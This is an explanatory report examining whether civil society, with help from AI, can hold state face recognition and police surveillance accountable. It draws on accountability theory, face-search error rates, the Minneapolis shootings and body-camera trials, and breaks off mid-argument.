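# Can civil society use AI to hold state AI surveillance accountable?

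## What accountability requires and where AI could help

State AI surveillance is government use of software that automatically identifies, tracks or scores people from images, vehicle data or records. Police forces and border agencies run face recognition on photographs and live video, search databases of passing vehicles' number plates, and use software to pick out people and events in camera footage. Civil society means people and organisations outside government and business, such as campaign groups, journalists, lawyers, academics and volunteers. They monitor these agencies, and some now use AI to do so. It is still unclear whether this monitoring can make a government answer for how it uses its systems.

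US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agents use a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan strangers' faces and search for them in government databases, and bystanders can film the agents as they do it. Videos of such scans were circulating on social media by October 2025. That month, *ICE and CBP Agents Are Scanning Peoples' Faces on the Street* (2025), published by the campaign site Ban the Cams, described officers stopping people, including minors, to check their identity and citizenship.

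The agent's phone almost immediately shows a person's name, date of birth and nationality, and whether an immigration judge has decided that the person should be deported, according to 404 Media's *Inside ICE's Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on the app's user manuals. The bystander's phone captures a video of someone whose name the bystander probably does not know. Filming does not protect the bystander from the app. The ACLU of Wisconsin, a civil liberties group, reports that agents in Minneapolis and Chicago used the technology on legal observers, peaceful protesters and US citizens.

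### Officers and systems

People who want accountability for a scene like this may be concerned with the agent's conduct or with the surveillance system, and public argument often confuses the two. Accountability for the agent's conduct covers whether there were grounds for the stop, whether the agent used force, and whether the agent's later account was true. Accountability for the system covers whom the agency searches, how accurately, and under what rule.

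Film can show how an agent behaves, such as scanning someone who objects, but it is poor evidence about the system behind the scan. It cannot show that the agency never meant to allow objections. Journalists established that from documents, mainly through public records requests. 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports, based on an internal document from the Department of Homeland Security, ICE's parent department, that ICE does not let people decline the scan and that the department keeps the photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. An agent's conduct and the department's rules also need different remedies. Disciplining an agent who shoved somebody would not change the 15-year rule, and a court order shortening the retention period would not address the shove.

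Systems also tend to spread responsibility so widely that no single person or body holds much of it. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compared six state AI systems, including Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, live face recognition vans in Britain and a Chinese policing platform, and followed each from the first idea through procurement, testing and daily use. Centralised systems under executive control often escaped formal oversight altogether, while fragmented ones spread accountability across many bodies. The paper also found "symbolic safeguards", which are accountability procedures that nobody meaningfully enforces. With only six systems, chosen partly because enough public documentation existed in English, the comparison cannot show how common these problems are. It does show why filming police officers may not capture the harmful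 decision, which can be a contract or a link between two databases.

### What counts as accountability

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must disclose, explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. This definition is narrower than the word's common use as loose praise for good government, and an outsider can check whether it is met.

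Transparency alone does not count as accountability under Bovens's definition, because it does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise what has come to light. A leaked manual or a film with ten million views can therefore contribute to accountability but does not establish it. An agency's publicity does not qualify either, because the agency must explain itself to a specific forum that can question it.

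For Bovens, accountability requires only that consequences be possible. These include fines and criminal penalties, but also a ruined reputation or the discomfort of explaining oneself in front of television cameras. A body other than the forum can impose them. Ombudsmen and auditors, for example, usually cannot enforce their recommendations, so they rely on a parliament to press the minister, who presses the agency.

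Civil society is in a similar position but has less standing. A newspaper can act as an informal forum because officials sometimes feel they must answer it. A group of volunteers with videos can rarely make a police chief reply, let alone discipline anyone, so civil society usually brings evidence to a body that can do both.

### The chain of accountability

The political scientist Johan Olsen, whom *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes, breaks accountability down into establishing facts, assigning responsibility, applying standards to conduct and having the capacity to sanction. For someone who starts from a particular abuse, that becomes a sequence of four steps. Somebody has to record the abuse. Somebody has to attribute it to a person or an agency. A forum has to believe the evidence. Then a body with authority has to act on it. These steps make up the chain of accountability,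 and since a failure at any one of them ends the matter, the chance of a consequence is a product:

P(consequence) = P(recorded) × P(attributed) × P(believed) × P(acted on)

Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded. As an illustration, suppose cameras catch 60% of abuses, observers can attribute 30% of those, a forum believes 80% of the attributed cases, and an authority acts on 5% of the cases the forum believes. The authority then acts on about seven abuses in every thousand (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.0072). The table shows how that figure changes when one part of the chain improves.

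| Change to the illustrative chain | Chance of a consequence |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.0072 |
| Every forum believes genuine evidence | 0.009 |
| Cameras record every abuse | 0.012 |
| Observers attribute every recorded abuse | 0.024 |
| Recording, attribution and belief all become perfect | 0.05 |
| Authorities act on half of believed cases, nothing else changes | 0.072 |

Making a step perfect multiplies the chance of a consequence by one over that step's starting probability, so improving the weakest step can raise the chance the most. Perfect attribution would be a large technical achievement, and it would raise the chance a little more than threefold. Increasing the willingness to act from 5% to 50% would raise it tenfold, more than perfecting the other three steps together.

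AI can help mostly with those other three. Software can search hundreds of hours of footage for the few seconds that matter, propose a name for a face, and look for signs that someone has altered a file. The same steps apply when the target is a system, but the recording may be a search log, which is the system's record of who searched it, when and for what stated reason. Software can read far more log entries than a volunteer can. People with authority, such as prosecutors and city councils, still decide whether to bring charges or cancel a contract.

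The product is a simplification, and it is probably too pessimistic in two respects. First, the steps influence one another. A prosecutor may be more willing to act when the evidence includes a name and an unbroken history of the file, so better attribution could raise the last number too. Second, the product counts abuses one at a time, but a single well-documented case sometimes changes a rule that governs thousands of encounters. The product is also too optimistic in one respect, because it leaves out mistakes. Software that names the wrong officer adds nothing to accountability and exposes an uninvolved person to accusation. How often that is likely to happen depends on how face recognition works, which is the same for the state's searches and civil society's.

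### How a face search works

The National Academies' *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts: a detector, a feature extractor and a comparator. The detector finds a face in an image, then crops, straightens and shrinks it, typically to a square between 112 and 256 pixels wide, which is too small to show skin pores or individual hairs. The feature extractor, a neural network, turns this image into an ordered list of numbers called a template. Developers train the network on many varied photographs so that pictures of the same person produce similar templates despite differences in lighting, angle, expression and age, while pictures of different people produce dissimilar ones. The comparator takes two templates and returns a similarity score, often between 0 and 1. The score is a matter of degree because no two photographs of a face are identical.

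Unlocking a phone takes one comparison, but identifying a stranger takes a one-to-many search, in which the software compares the stranger's template with every template in a gallery, the stored set of named face images. The search produces a ranked list of candidates. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (2025) explains in its assessment of police face recognition that two settings shape this list, namely how many top matches the system returns and the minimum score a match needs to be included. If the gallery contains a photograph of the stranger, it should appear on the list, preferably at the top; otherwise the list should be empty.

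When a person is not in the gallery, a search with no threshold, or a low one, still returns a top-ranked candidate, who is necessarily the wrong person. *Are You In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) adds a separate classifier that estimates whether the person being searched for is in the gallery. The approach proved viable on mugshot-quality images and on images degraded by blur, low resolution or sunglasses, with similar accuracy across demographic groups.

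Headline accuracy figures for facial recognition usually describe an easier task than identifying people in the field. According to a National Academies report, leading algorithms from 2023 returned the correct entry in 99.9% of searches of a mugshot database of 12 million identities. Those photographs came from cooperative subjects under nearly ideal conditions, and the person was in the database. Accuracy drops sharply without such conditions, according to the same report. An agent scanning a reluctant stranger lacks them, as does a volunteer working from a frame of shaky video.

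For wrong names, the figure to watch is the false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that the software wrongly scores as the same person. It can be tiny and still cause trouble, because a one-to-many search makes so many comparisons:

expected false matches per search = gallery size × false match rate

According to 404 Media, the ICE app draws on a bank of 200 million images. Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) charts the progress of algorithms at a false match rate of one in a million. At that rate, a search for someone with no photograph in the gallery would return about 200 images of other people above the match threshold. This example illustrates scale and does not estimate the app's performance, since an operator with so large a gallery can set a much stricter threshold, though it would then miss more true matches.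 Galleries also grow. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion-Image Database* (2026) describes federal records that put the government's holdings at more than 1.2 billion face images. A gallery six times as large produces six times as many false matches unless the threshold rises too.

NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) sets out the formula's limits. It holds for algorithms that search by making a series of separate one-to-one comparisons, as most do. The chance that such a search yields at least one false match is 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, where FMR is the false match rate and N is the gallery size. This is close to FMR × N when that product is far below one, but when the product is 200, a false match is almost certain. A significant minority of algorithms work differently, and some of them adjust their scores so that false matches do not become more frequent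 as the gallery grows. The error rates of such algorithms can be measured only by running trial searches.

NIST also shows why some groups may suffer more false matches than others. The number depends on how many of a group's members are in the gallery, how readily the software confuses them with one another and with outsiders, and how often officers search for people from that group. A police force that searches for one neighbourhood's residents ten times as often will, other things equal, produce ten times as many false matches among them, even if the software is equally accurate for every face. Outsiders need the gallery's make-up, the threshold and the search counts to check for this, and the agency holds all of them.

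Volunteers who use face recognition to identify officers also risk false matches. Their galleries are far smaller, so they contain fewer chance resemblances. But a small gallery is also more likely to lack the officer they are looking for, in which case the top candidate is someone else.

### Whether watching back can balance power

The idea that people should turn surveillance tools on those who use them is older than the current software. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003), in *Sousveillance*, named the practice by joining the French *sous*, below, to *veiller*, to watch. They wanted more equality between the watcher and the watched. They called the alternative, regulating cameras, "as much pacifier as solution", because outside bodies would still hold the information and the people recorded would have little power over those bodies. Their best-known example was George Holliday's videotape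 of Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King, which led to the officers' trial but, they noted, not to their conviction.

Mann and his students also tested the idea in 2001, taking wearable cameras and computers, some hidden and some conspicuous, into the streets, shops and malls of a large Canadian city. Conspicuous recording often prompted on-site surveillance staff to respond with a performance of their own. Mann later called the goal "equiveillance", a balance in which people can build a case from evidence they have gathered themselves instead of depending on records the other side controls. The performances show that being filmed unsettles a guard or a shop manager, but they provide little evidence about head offices. Mann and colleagues did not claim to understand the internal politics of the organisations they were provoking.

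The physicist and novelist David Brin took the argument further in his book *The Transparent Society*. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two imaginary cities with cameras on every lamp post. In one, the pictures go only to the police. In the other, any citizen can view any camera, including those inside police headquarters and the camera control room, so an officer making an arrest knows that strangers may be watching. Brin thought it was already too late to keep the cameras out by law, and that the only question left was who would control them. He also anticipated face search in private hands. He asked whether anyone might set software to find one face in a crowd, and whether safety might eventually come from citizens' own search programs, which would alert people to whoever was watching them.

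The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"*, replied that equal visibility does not help when power is unequal. A police officer who demands identification can use it to search databases, open a record or put the person on a watch list. A citizen who asks for the officer's identification gains nothing comparable. Schneier suggested treating existing power as an exponent applied to new information. With made-up numbers, if a disclosure is worth 2, a party with power 1 gets 2 from it and a party with power 5 gets 32. More disclosure by everyone would then widen the gap. The agent and the bystander, each with a phone, fit this description closely.

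Schneier did not oppose filming the police, because he thought forced openness narrows the gap in power when it applies to government and widens it when it applies to ordinary people. His essay gives the example of Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested over a shooting in 2005. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player. The detective, Christopher Perino, later denied under oath that any questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and Perino faced a perjury indictment. The case had everything accountability requires: a recording, a named speaker, a court with reason to believe the recording, and a prosecutor willing to act.

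Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that open societies have learned to manage differences in power, and that secrecy makes those differences worse. They can set elites against each other, such as unions against management, tort lawyers against large corporations, and regulators against business magnates. Citizens can also pool their influence in non-governmental organisations, which raises what Brin calls their common "Schneier exponent". Brin asks who would decide which people count as powerful enough to watch if only the powerful were watched, and suspects that the powerful would. As evidence that citizens can win, Brin claims that judges throw out the arrests of people who film the police "every time", but gives no count.

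Brin and Schneier agree on more than their exchange suggests, since both want cameras on the police. Brin's point about pooling is the stronger part of his reply, because an organisation can pay for lawyers, keep an archive and pursue a case for years, which a lone bystander cannot. Pooled influence can bring a case to a forum with the power to impose consequences, but Schneier's objection still holds where no such forum exists or where it declines to act.

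Torin Monahan's *Counter-surveillance as Political Intervention?* (2006) raises a different doubt, about what activists target. Monahan looked at people who disabled cameras, mapped the least-surveilled routes through a city, filmed surveillance staff or staged plays in front of cameras. Monahan argues that such activism tends to turn surveillance into a problem between individuals and leaves the institutions, policies and cultural assumptions behind it largely unchallenged. The argument is theoretical, concerns the activism of its time and includes no measurement of effects. It does not fit everything civil society does now, since records requests that reveal retention rules and independent tests of police algorithms both target institutions directly. It applies much better to sites that identify individual officers from their faces. Even if such a site named every agent correctly, the agency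 would still have the same face gallery, match threshold and rules about whom to search.

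## What bystander video has and has not changed

Accountability starts with a recording, which most people make on a phone. Bystander video, meaning footage of officials filmed by members of the public, is valuable mainly because the officials don't control it. A police department writes the incident report, stores its officers' footage and decides when to release either, but it cannot withhold or edit a clip that a stranger has already posted.

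### George Floyd and the first police statement

Within hours of George Floyd's death on 25 May 2020, the Minneapolis police issued a statement headed "Man Dies After Medical Incident During Police Interaction". It said the suspect had physically resisted officers and appeared to be in medical distress once handcuffed. It did not mention that an officer, Derek Chauvin, had knelt on Floyd's neck for more than nine minutes. Darnella Frazier, aged 17, had filmed this from the pavement and posted her video on Facebook that night. The department fired Chauvin and three other officers the next day, and in April 2021 a jury convicted Chauvin of murder.

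Every step of the chain worked in that case, and the outcome did not depend on the video alone. Chauvin wore a uniform and his employer knew who he was, so attribution was easy. The jury also saw body-camera footage and heard medical experts, and Minneapolis's police chief testified against him. Frazier's recording made the police's first account untenable before any serious investigation had begun.

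Convictions of this kind are rare. Police in the United States shoot and kill about 1,000 people a year. The criminologist Philip Stinson, who tracks criminal cases against officers, had counted roughly 140 charged with murder or manslaughter over on-duty shootings from 2005 to the spring of 2021. Courts had convicted fewer than a third of them by then, often of a lesser offence. That is about one charge for every hundred deaths and three convictions for every thousand. Many of those shootings were probably lawful, so the figures do not give the share of abuses that go unpunished. They also do not separate filmed deaths from unfilmed ones, so they cannot be used to measure how much video raises the chance of a conviction. Video does not guarantee one, and in the Rodney King case it took a second, federal trial to convict two of the officers.

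### Public opinion after the Floyd video

A video might also change what the public thinks of the police, which could make reform easier even where no officer goes to prison. Reny and Newman (2021), in *The Opinion-Mobilizing Effect of Social Protest against Police Violence*, tested this with a survey of about 6,250 Americans a week, which collected 378,507 responses from July 2019 to September 2020. Because the survey ran daily, they could compare answers just before and just after 28 May 2020, the day after protests spread across the country. They used regression discontinuity in time, which fits one trend to the days before the cut-off and another to the days after, and takes the gap between them at the cut-off as the effect.

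Unfavourable views of the police rose by 0.28 points on a four-point scale (27% of a standard deviation), and belief that Black Americans face discrimination rose by 0.19 points on a five-point scale (16%). These are substantial shifts for attitudes that normally hardly change. But almost all the change came from strong Democrats and people who scored low on measures of racial prejudice. White respondents moved back towards their earlier views over the following months, while the change lasted longer among Black, Latino and Asian respondents.

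The video, the protests and the news coverage all arrived within about two days, so the jump cannot be attributed to the video alone. Reny and Newman also examined 15 other police killings of unarmed Black people during the survey that set off no national protests or major coverage, and found that attitudes to the police barely changed around those dates. They conclude that a killing probably changes opinion through the protest that follows it. However, they compared killings by the protest that followed, and did not test whether a filmed killing has more effect than an unfilmed one. Frazier's video may have been essential to the protests, but perhaps would have had little effect without them.

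### Emergency calls and police activity

Exposing police violence could also do harm: if people who learn of it stop calling the police, crimes in their neighbourhoods may go unreported. *Police Violence and Citizen Crime Reporting in the Black Community*, by Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk, looked for this effect in Milwaukee, where off-duty white officers beat Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man, in October 2004. No video was involved, although the case is often cited in arguments about viral video. The public learned of the beating in February 2005, when the *Milwaukee Journal Sentinel* printed a doctor's photograph of Jude's swollen face.

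Desmond and colleagues counted weekly 911 calls reporting crime in each of 596 small neighbourhoods. They used the trend before the story to project how many calls to expect, controlling for recorded crime and the time of year, and compared that with the actual number. They estimated that residents made about 22,200 fewer calls than expected over more than a year, with over half of the drop in Black neighbourhoods. Calls from Black neighbourhoods had not dropped in the weeks right after the beating, which suggests that publicity caused the later drop.

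Zoorob (2020), in *Do Police Brutality Stories Reduce 911 Calls?*, showed that the estimate depended on one extreme value in the last week of data, 47 weeks after the story. Without that week, the same analysis found no statistically significant fall in calls. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk (2020), in *Evidence of the Effect of Police Violence on Citizen Crime Reporting*, agreed that the week deserved scrutiny and dropped it, but also controlled for temperature. They argued that because the story broke in February, when crime is at its lowest, calls should have risen as the weather warmed but instead stayed flat. In one of their new models, calls fell and then returned to the expected level within a few months.

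The authors call the new results highly consistent with the old ones, but a dip of a few months is much smaller than a loss lasting more than a year. Even the dip may not be real if temperature doesn't adequately capture the usual spring rise in calls. The Milwaukee evidence is too weak to support an argument against publishing footage.

Police may also respond to exposure by doing less. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, in *Policing the Police* (2020), studied federal investigations into whether police departments had a pattern of unlawful conduct. On average, crime fell after investigations that did not follow a viral incident. In the five cities where a viral incident of deadly force came first, they estimated almost 900 extra homicides and almost 34,000 extra felonies over two years. Their leading explanation was a sudden drop in police activity. In Chicago, contacts between officers and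 civilians fell by almost 90% in the month after the investigation began. But Chicago officers also had to start completing a longer form for each stop at about that time, which makes the cause of the drop hard to identify. The estimates of extra crime also come from only five cities, and the effects of the viral incident, the protests and the investigation are hard to separate in each.

Later evidence is less alarming. *The George Floyd Effect*, by Roman, Fredriksson and colleagues, analysed police stops in Seattle, Austin, Philadelphia and Los Angeles around the 2020 protests. Stops dropped sharply in all four cities and stayed down. The share of stops that led to an arrest rose everywhere, and the gap between Black and white stop rates narrowed in three of the four. The study found no consistent rise in violent crime. A fall in stops can therefore mean that officers have abandoned a neighbourhood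 or that they have given up stops with little justification, and the number of stops alone is not enough to tell which. *Police violence fatalities and trust in communities*, which applied the Milwaukee design elsewhere, found that officers moved their discretionary work away from mainly Black neighbourhoods to other parts of the city.

All these studies measure what happens after violence becomes public. There is little evidence on whether an officer behaves differently because a bystander is filming. Researchers can compare shifts with and without body cameras because a police department can choose which shifts get them, but nobody can assign bystanders this way. People tend to start filming once an encounter has turned tense, so a simple comparison would probably find more force in filmed encounters even if filming restrained officers. Departments also don't track which encounters bystanders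 film. Deterrence is a plausible benefit of filming, but nobody has established how large it is.

### Why viewers of one video disagree

In *Scott v. Harris* (2007), the US Supreme Court treated police video as if it could settle the case by itself. A sheriff's deputy in Georgia had ended a car chase by ramming Victor Harris's car, leaving Harris paralysed. The justices watched footage from the police cars and ruled eight to one that no reasonable jury could believe Harris's version of events, so his claim never went to trial.

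Dan Kahan, David Hoffman and Donald Braman tested that in *Whose Eyes Are You Going to Believe?* (2009) by showing the footage to a diverse sample of 1,350 Americans. A substantial majority agreed with the Court that the chase had endangered the public enough to justify the ramming. Black respondents, people on low incomes, liberals and Democrats were noticeably less likely to agree. Kahan and his colleagues attribute the split to motivated perception, in which people unconsciously see the facts in ways that fit the values of their groups. They argue that a court should hesitate to call a reading of a video unreasonable when whole sections of the public share it, though they do not conclude that every reading is equally good.

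Their experiment asked viewers to judge risk, and values can easily affect that judgement. Viewers have much less room to disagree about whether a man is holding a phone. Footage is most useful for establishing where people and objects were and in what order things happened, and both questions were central to the two killings in Minneapolis in January 2026.

### Renee Good

On 7 January, during a large federal immigration operation in the city, the ICE officer Jonathan Ross shot and killed Renee Good, 37, in her car. Donald Trump wrote that she "ran over the ICE Officer", and the Homeland Security Secretary, Kristi Noem, called her a domestic terrorist. Two bystander videos were already circulating. The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Bystander videos contradict Trump claim that Good ‘ran over’ ICE agent* (2026) describes a close-range clip in which Good reverses and then drives forward with her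 front wheels turned away from Ross. Ross fires three times, stays on his feet and walks away.

It is harder to tell whether the car touched him. In the second clip, filmed from down the street, the car appears to push him backwards. The New York Times lined that clip up with the first and concluded that he was not being run over, as Bauder (2026) reports in *5 years between George Floyd and Renee Good videos, confusion has increased*. The Associated Press and the Washington Post both found it unclear whether the car made contact, as did Human Rights Watch's *US Minneapolis killing by ICE unjustified* (2026), which drew on four videos.

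Ross filmed one of the four himself, on his phone. Two days after the shooting, the conservative Minnesota site Alpha News published his 47-second recording, which the Department of Homeland Security later reposted, according to Michigan Public (2026). The clip showed that Good had spoken to Ross and that her wife had urged her to drive away just before the shots. It did not show whether the car hit him, the Daily Herald reports. Vice President JD Vance nevertheless said it proved that Ross had fired in self-defence, and the Democratic Senate leader, Chuck Schumer, asked how anyone could watch it and agree with Vance.

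The analysts also differ on where Ross stood when he began to fire, which could matter more in law than whether the car brushed him. ABC News' *Trump administration stopped sharing evidence in Good and Pretti killings* (2026), an Associated Press report, places him in front of the car for the first shot and about an arm's length from the driver's open window for the other two. Human Rights Watch places him to the left of the car and outside its direct path when he fired. A frame-by-frame Washington Post analysis, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that the car moved towards him but that he fired at least two of the three shots from its side. Self-defence is easier to claim for the first shot than for the later ones, which the footage shows most clearly.

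Seeing the video did not necessarily change minds. When a New York Times reporter questioned Trump about the shooting, he had an aide play one of the clips and then repeated his claim that Good had run the officer over. A YouGov poll found that 70% of Americans had seen footage of the shooting, according to WYSU's *Bystander videos have long shaped public opinion of police violence* (2026), an NPR report. The argument over the shooting still ran largely along party lines.

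### Alex Pretti

Border Patrol officers shot and killed Alex Pretti, a 37-year-old intensive care nurse, shortly after 9 a.m. on 24 January. At 11:31 the Department of Homeland Security posted that he had approached officers with a handgun, had "violently resisted" when they tried to disarm him, and seemed to have wanted to "massacre law enforcement". Noem said later that day that he had been "brandishing". By midday, reporters had collected footage from several angles.

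*How We Determined That Minneapolis Videos Contradicted Federal Officials* (Scheffler, 2026) explains how the New York Times team that Scheffler leads collected and analysed the footage. The reporters could not compel anyone to hand over evidence, so they searched the web and approached witnesses. They relied on six bystander videos of the shooting and gathered about a dozen more of what came before and after. Most such clips last a few seconds, shake badly or have someone standing in the way. The team synchronised them so that one camera could show an action hidden from another, then went through them frame by frame, noting hand movements, words and lines of sight. Several people examined the same material and checked one another's readings to guard against seeing what they expected to see.

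Synchronising clips requires an event that more than one of them captured, such as a gunshot or a sudden movement. A sound is a convenient marker, but it reaches a phone 30 metres away almost a tenth of a second late, which is nearly three frames of ordinary video. That delay would be trivial in most reconstructions, but it needs attention in this one because a crucial interval lasted less than a second.

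The newsrooms' reconstructions agree on the main sequence. Pretti was filming agents with his phone. As agents shoved a woman, he put himself between her and them, and an agent sprayed him in the face with a chemical irritant. Several agents forced him to the ground. Agents shouted that he had a gun about eight seconds after they pinned him, according to the Times analysis quoted in FactCheck.org's *Video Analyses at Odds with DHS Statements on Minneapolis Shooting* (2026). One agent pulled a handgun from the group and moved away with it. The first of what appear to be ten shots came less than a second later, by the Washington Post's timing.

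The Minnesota Star Tribune's *Fact check* (2026) compared each of the officials' claims with witness accounts and more than half a dozen videos. The table combines its findings with those of the other newsrooms.

| Official claim | What the evidence shows |
|---|---|
| Pretti approached officers with a handgun, "brandishing" it | He holds a phone. No clip shows the gun in his hand, and CNN found that officers seemed to approach him. |
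| He violently resisted an attempt to disarm him | He appears to resist as agents force him down. No clip shows him trying to draw the gun, and an agent seems to remove it before the first shot. |
| He meant to massacre officers | Video cannot reveal his intent, and officials released no evidence of it. |
| Medics gave aid immediately | He lies motionless as agents back away. A paediatrician said in court records that agents at first refused to let them through, and that none was giving him CPR. |

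The videos disproved the claim that Pretti had confronted officers with a drawn weapon, but they did not establish what the officer who fired first believed. The agents may not have known that Pretti was armed until he was on the ground, and the Washington Post could not tell whether the others realised that a colleague had taken the gun. Mustian and Biesecker (2026), in *Videos of deadly Minneapolis shooting of Alex Pretti contradict Trump administration statements*, quote Charles Key, a former police lieutenant, who said that judging the shooting would depend entirely on when the pistol became visible and how, if at all, Pretti displayed or used it. Several use-of-force specialists told them that the videos alone would neither clear the officers nor support a prosecution. The missing evidence included the officers' body-camera footage and the recording on Pretti's phone, both held by the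 federal government.

People did this work by looking closely, and Scheffler describes it as painstaking and slow. AI was mostly a nuisance in the Minneapolis cases, where people used it to make false images supposedly showing the face of the masked agent who shot Good, and to fake footage of the protests.

### What officials did in response

Some officials softened their language within a day of Pretti's death. Trump declined to say that the shooting was justified and promised a review. Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol commander who led the operation, called it a preventable tragedy, although he told CNN the same day that Noem's account was "100% spot on". The International Association of Chiefs of Police asked the White House to convene talks between federal, state and local forces. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told NPR that the videos had made the administration's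 first account impossible to sustain. That fairly describes the press coverage, but officials also faced large protests and a second death in under three weeks, so the footage alone cannot explain the change of tone. By late October 2026, no prosecutor had charged anyone over either killing, and state investigators were still in court seeking evidence from the federal government.

The effect of video is easier to trace in a shooting that drew less attention. On 14 January an ICE officer in Minneapolis shot Julio Cesar Sosa-Celis, a Venezuelan man, in the thigh. Federal prosecutors charged him and another man, Alfredo Aljorna, with beating the officer with a broom handle and a snow shovel. GBH's *Minnesota shooting of Venezuelan man is the latest where video evidence contradicts* (2026) reports that in February the prosecutors asked a judge to dismiss the case, citing new video. It lists the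 case among at least five shootings in which video contradicted immigration officials' first descriptions. The government suspended two officers and opened a criminal investigation into whether they had lied under oath, according to the Associated Press' *Video brings new scrutiny to an ICE shooting in Minneapolis* (2026).

In this case, video cleared two accused men and put officers under investigation. The much more famous clips in the Good and Pretti cases had done neither. There was also less to prove with the footage here, because the officers had given sworn accounts of specific acts, which a recording can contradict directly, whereas a murder charge would require a judgement about what an officer reasonably feared.

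No bystander had filmed the shooting. The recording came from a city-owned security camera, which the agency did not control. Federal investigators could have viewed the recording within hours of the shooting, according to a New York Times finding that WTOP reports. By the time they looked at it, the two men had been facing charges for almost three weeks.

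## Police body cameras and AI analysis of their footage

Police officers wear body cameras, usually on the chest, and their agency normally controls the footage. The cameras record many encounters that no bystander films, including those inside homes and on empty roads. They spread quickly in the United States after a police officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. The R Street Institute's *The Past, Present, and Future of Police Body Cameras* recounts that the Obama administration then announced $75 million to help equip as many as 50,000 officers. Supporters hoped that officers would behave better on camera, and that footage would establish what had happened when they behaved badly. Researchers have mostly tested whether officers behave better, and seldom whether footage leads to consequences.

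### What the trials found

The first randomised trial of police body cameras began in February 2012 in Rialto, a Californian city of 100,000 people. *The Effect of Police Body-Worn Cameras on Use of Force* (Ariel, Farrar and Sutherland, 2014) describes the trial, which randomly assigned officers to wear cameras on 489 shifts over a year and to go without on 499. All 54 of the city's frontline officers took part, and Farrar was their chief. The department recorded 8 uses of force on shifts with cameras and 17 on shifts without.

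The researchers estimated that force was about twice as likely without cameras, but with only 25 incidents, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.91 to 4.78 times as likely. A second calculation, based on the number of contacts with the public, did reach statistical significance. Complaints fell from 24 in the year before the trial to three during it, but two of those three concerned shifts with cameras. The evidence that cameras reduced complaints therefore comes only from the before-and-after comparison, not from the random assignment.

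Washington, DC, ran a much larger trial as it introduced cameras in 2015 and 2016. *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* (Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock) compares 1,189 officers assigned cameras with 1,035 assigned none. The officers largely kept to their groups. Those with cameras uploaded about 665 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. The best estimate was that cameras led to 74 more uses of force a year per 1,000 officers, but the standard error was 87, so the plausible range runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more. Complaints, arrests and court outcomes showed no significant effect either, and the results were similar in all seven police districts.

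*Body-worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) pooled 30 studies completed by September 2019. Cameras reduced complaints by 16.6%, with an interval from a 30% reduction to one of just under 1%. Use of force fell by an estimated 6.8%, but the interval ran from a 19.5% fall to a 7.9% rise. Complaints may have fallen because officers treated people better, or because people decided that complaining was pointless or that the footage would contradict them.

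*Body-Worn Cameras in Policing* (Williams, Weil and colleagues, 2021) added two large studies to that pool, a trial in New York City and a comparison of more than 2,000 departments. The estimated fall in force grew to 9.6% but was still not statistically significant (p = 0.152). The paper also put a money value on each effect and calculated that cameras return about $4.95 in benefits for every dollar spent. The calculation uses the best estimate of each effect, whether or not it is statistically significant, which is reasonable for a city that must decide now. However, the ratio depends heavily on reduced force, which accounts for most of the benefit and is the effect the trials have had most trouble establishing.

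Newer studies have found a wider range of results. Barbosa, Fetzer and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Technology*, gave cameras to 150 officers in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina for three months in 2018, with 295 others as controls. Police were 61.2% less likely to use force when an officer at the scene had a camera. The figures come from the officers' own logs, but officers with cameras also filed fewer incomplete reports and recorded 69% more domestic violence, so they were probably not just underreporting force. One Australian trial found more force and more complaints with cameras, according to the *Body-worn Cameras* page of CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's ratings site. Headley, Baker and Kang (2025) followed 697 US police agencies over 12 years. They found that cameras were associated with fewer arrests of Black people, particularly for alcohol offences, where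 officers have wide discretion, but found no significant change in the arrest rate of white people, according to Georgetown University's *Technology & Justice*.

### Why the results differ

One explanation is that officers often choose when to record. Ariel and colleagues tested this in 2016 by reanalysing ten trials. Use of force was 37% lower with cameras where officers had followed the protocol, which meant recording whole encounters and telling people about the camera. It was 71% higher where officers had used their own judgement about when to record. The researchers sorted the trials by compliance afterwards, so departments that followed the protocol may also have been better supervised in other ways. Lum and colleagues found a similar pattern but say it needs more assessment. Departments can influence when officers record. *Departmental policies key to police officers' decisions to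 activate body-worn cameras* (2022) reports that written policy may have been the most important factor in whether officers in Phoenix switched their cameras on. But discretion doesn't explain the Washington result, because officers there recorded almost every call they were supposed to.

Contamination is another possible explanation. Officers without cameras work alongside officers who have them, and may behave as though they were wearing one too. In Rialto, the same officers worked both kinds of shift, and use-of-force incidents across the department fell from 67 to 25, more than the camera shifts alone could explain. Ariel, Sutherland and colleagues (2016), in *Contagious Accountability*, reported a similar pattern in trials at seven sites, where complaints fell by 93% from the previous year with no significant difference between shifts with and without cameras. They concluded that the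 effect had spread, but there was no unaffected group to compare against, so something else could have caused the whole fall.

Contamination can make a trial underestimate the effect of body cameras. Suppose officers attend calls in random pairs, and a camera on either officer reduces both officers' use of force by 20%. A trial that compares officers with and without cameras would measure a smaller reduction, because some officers without cameras would be paired with officers wearing them.

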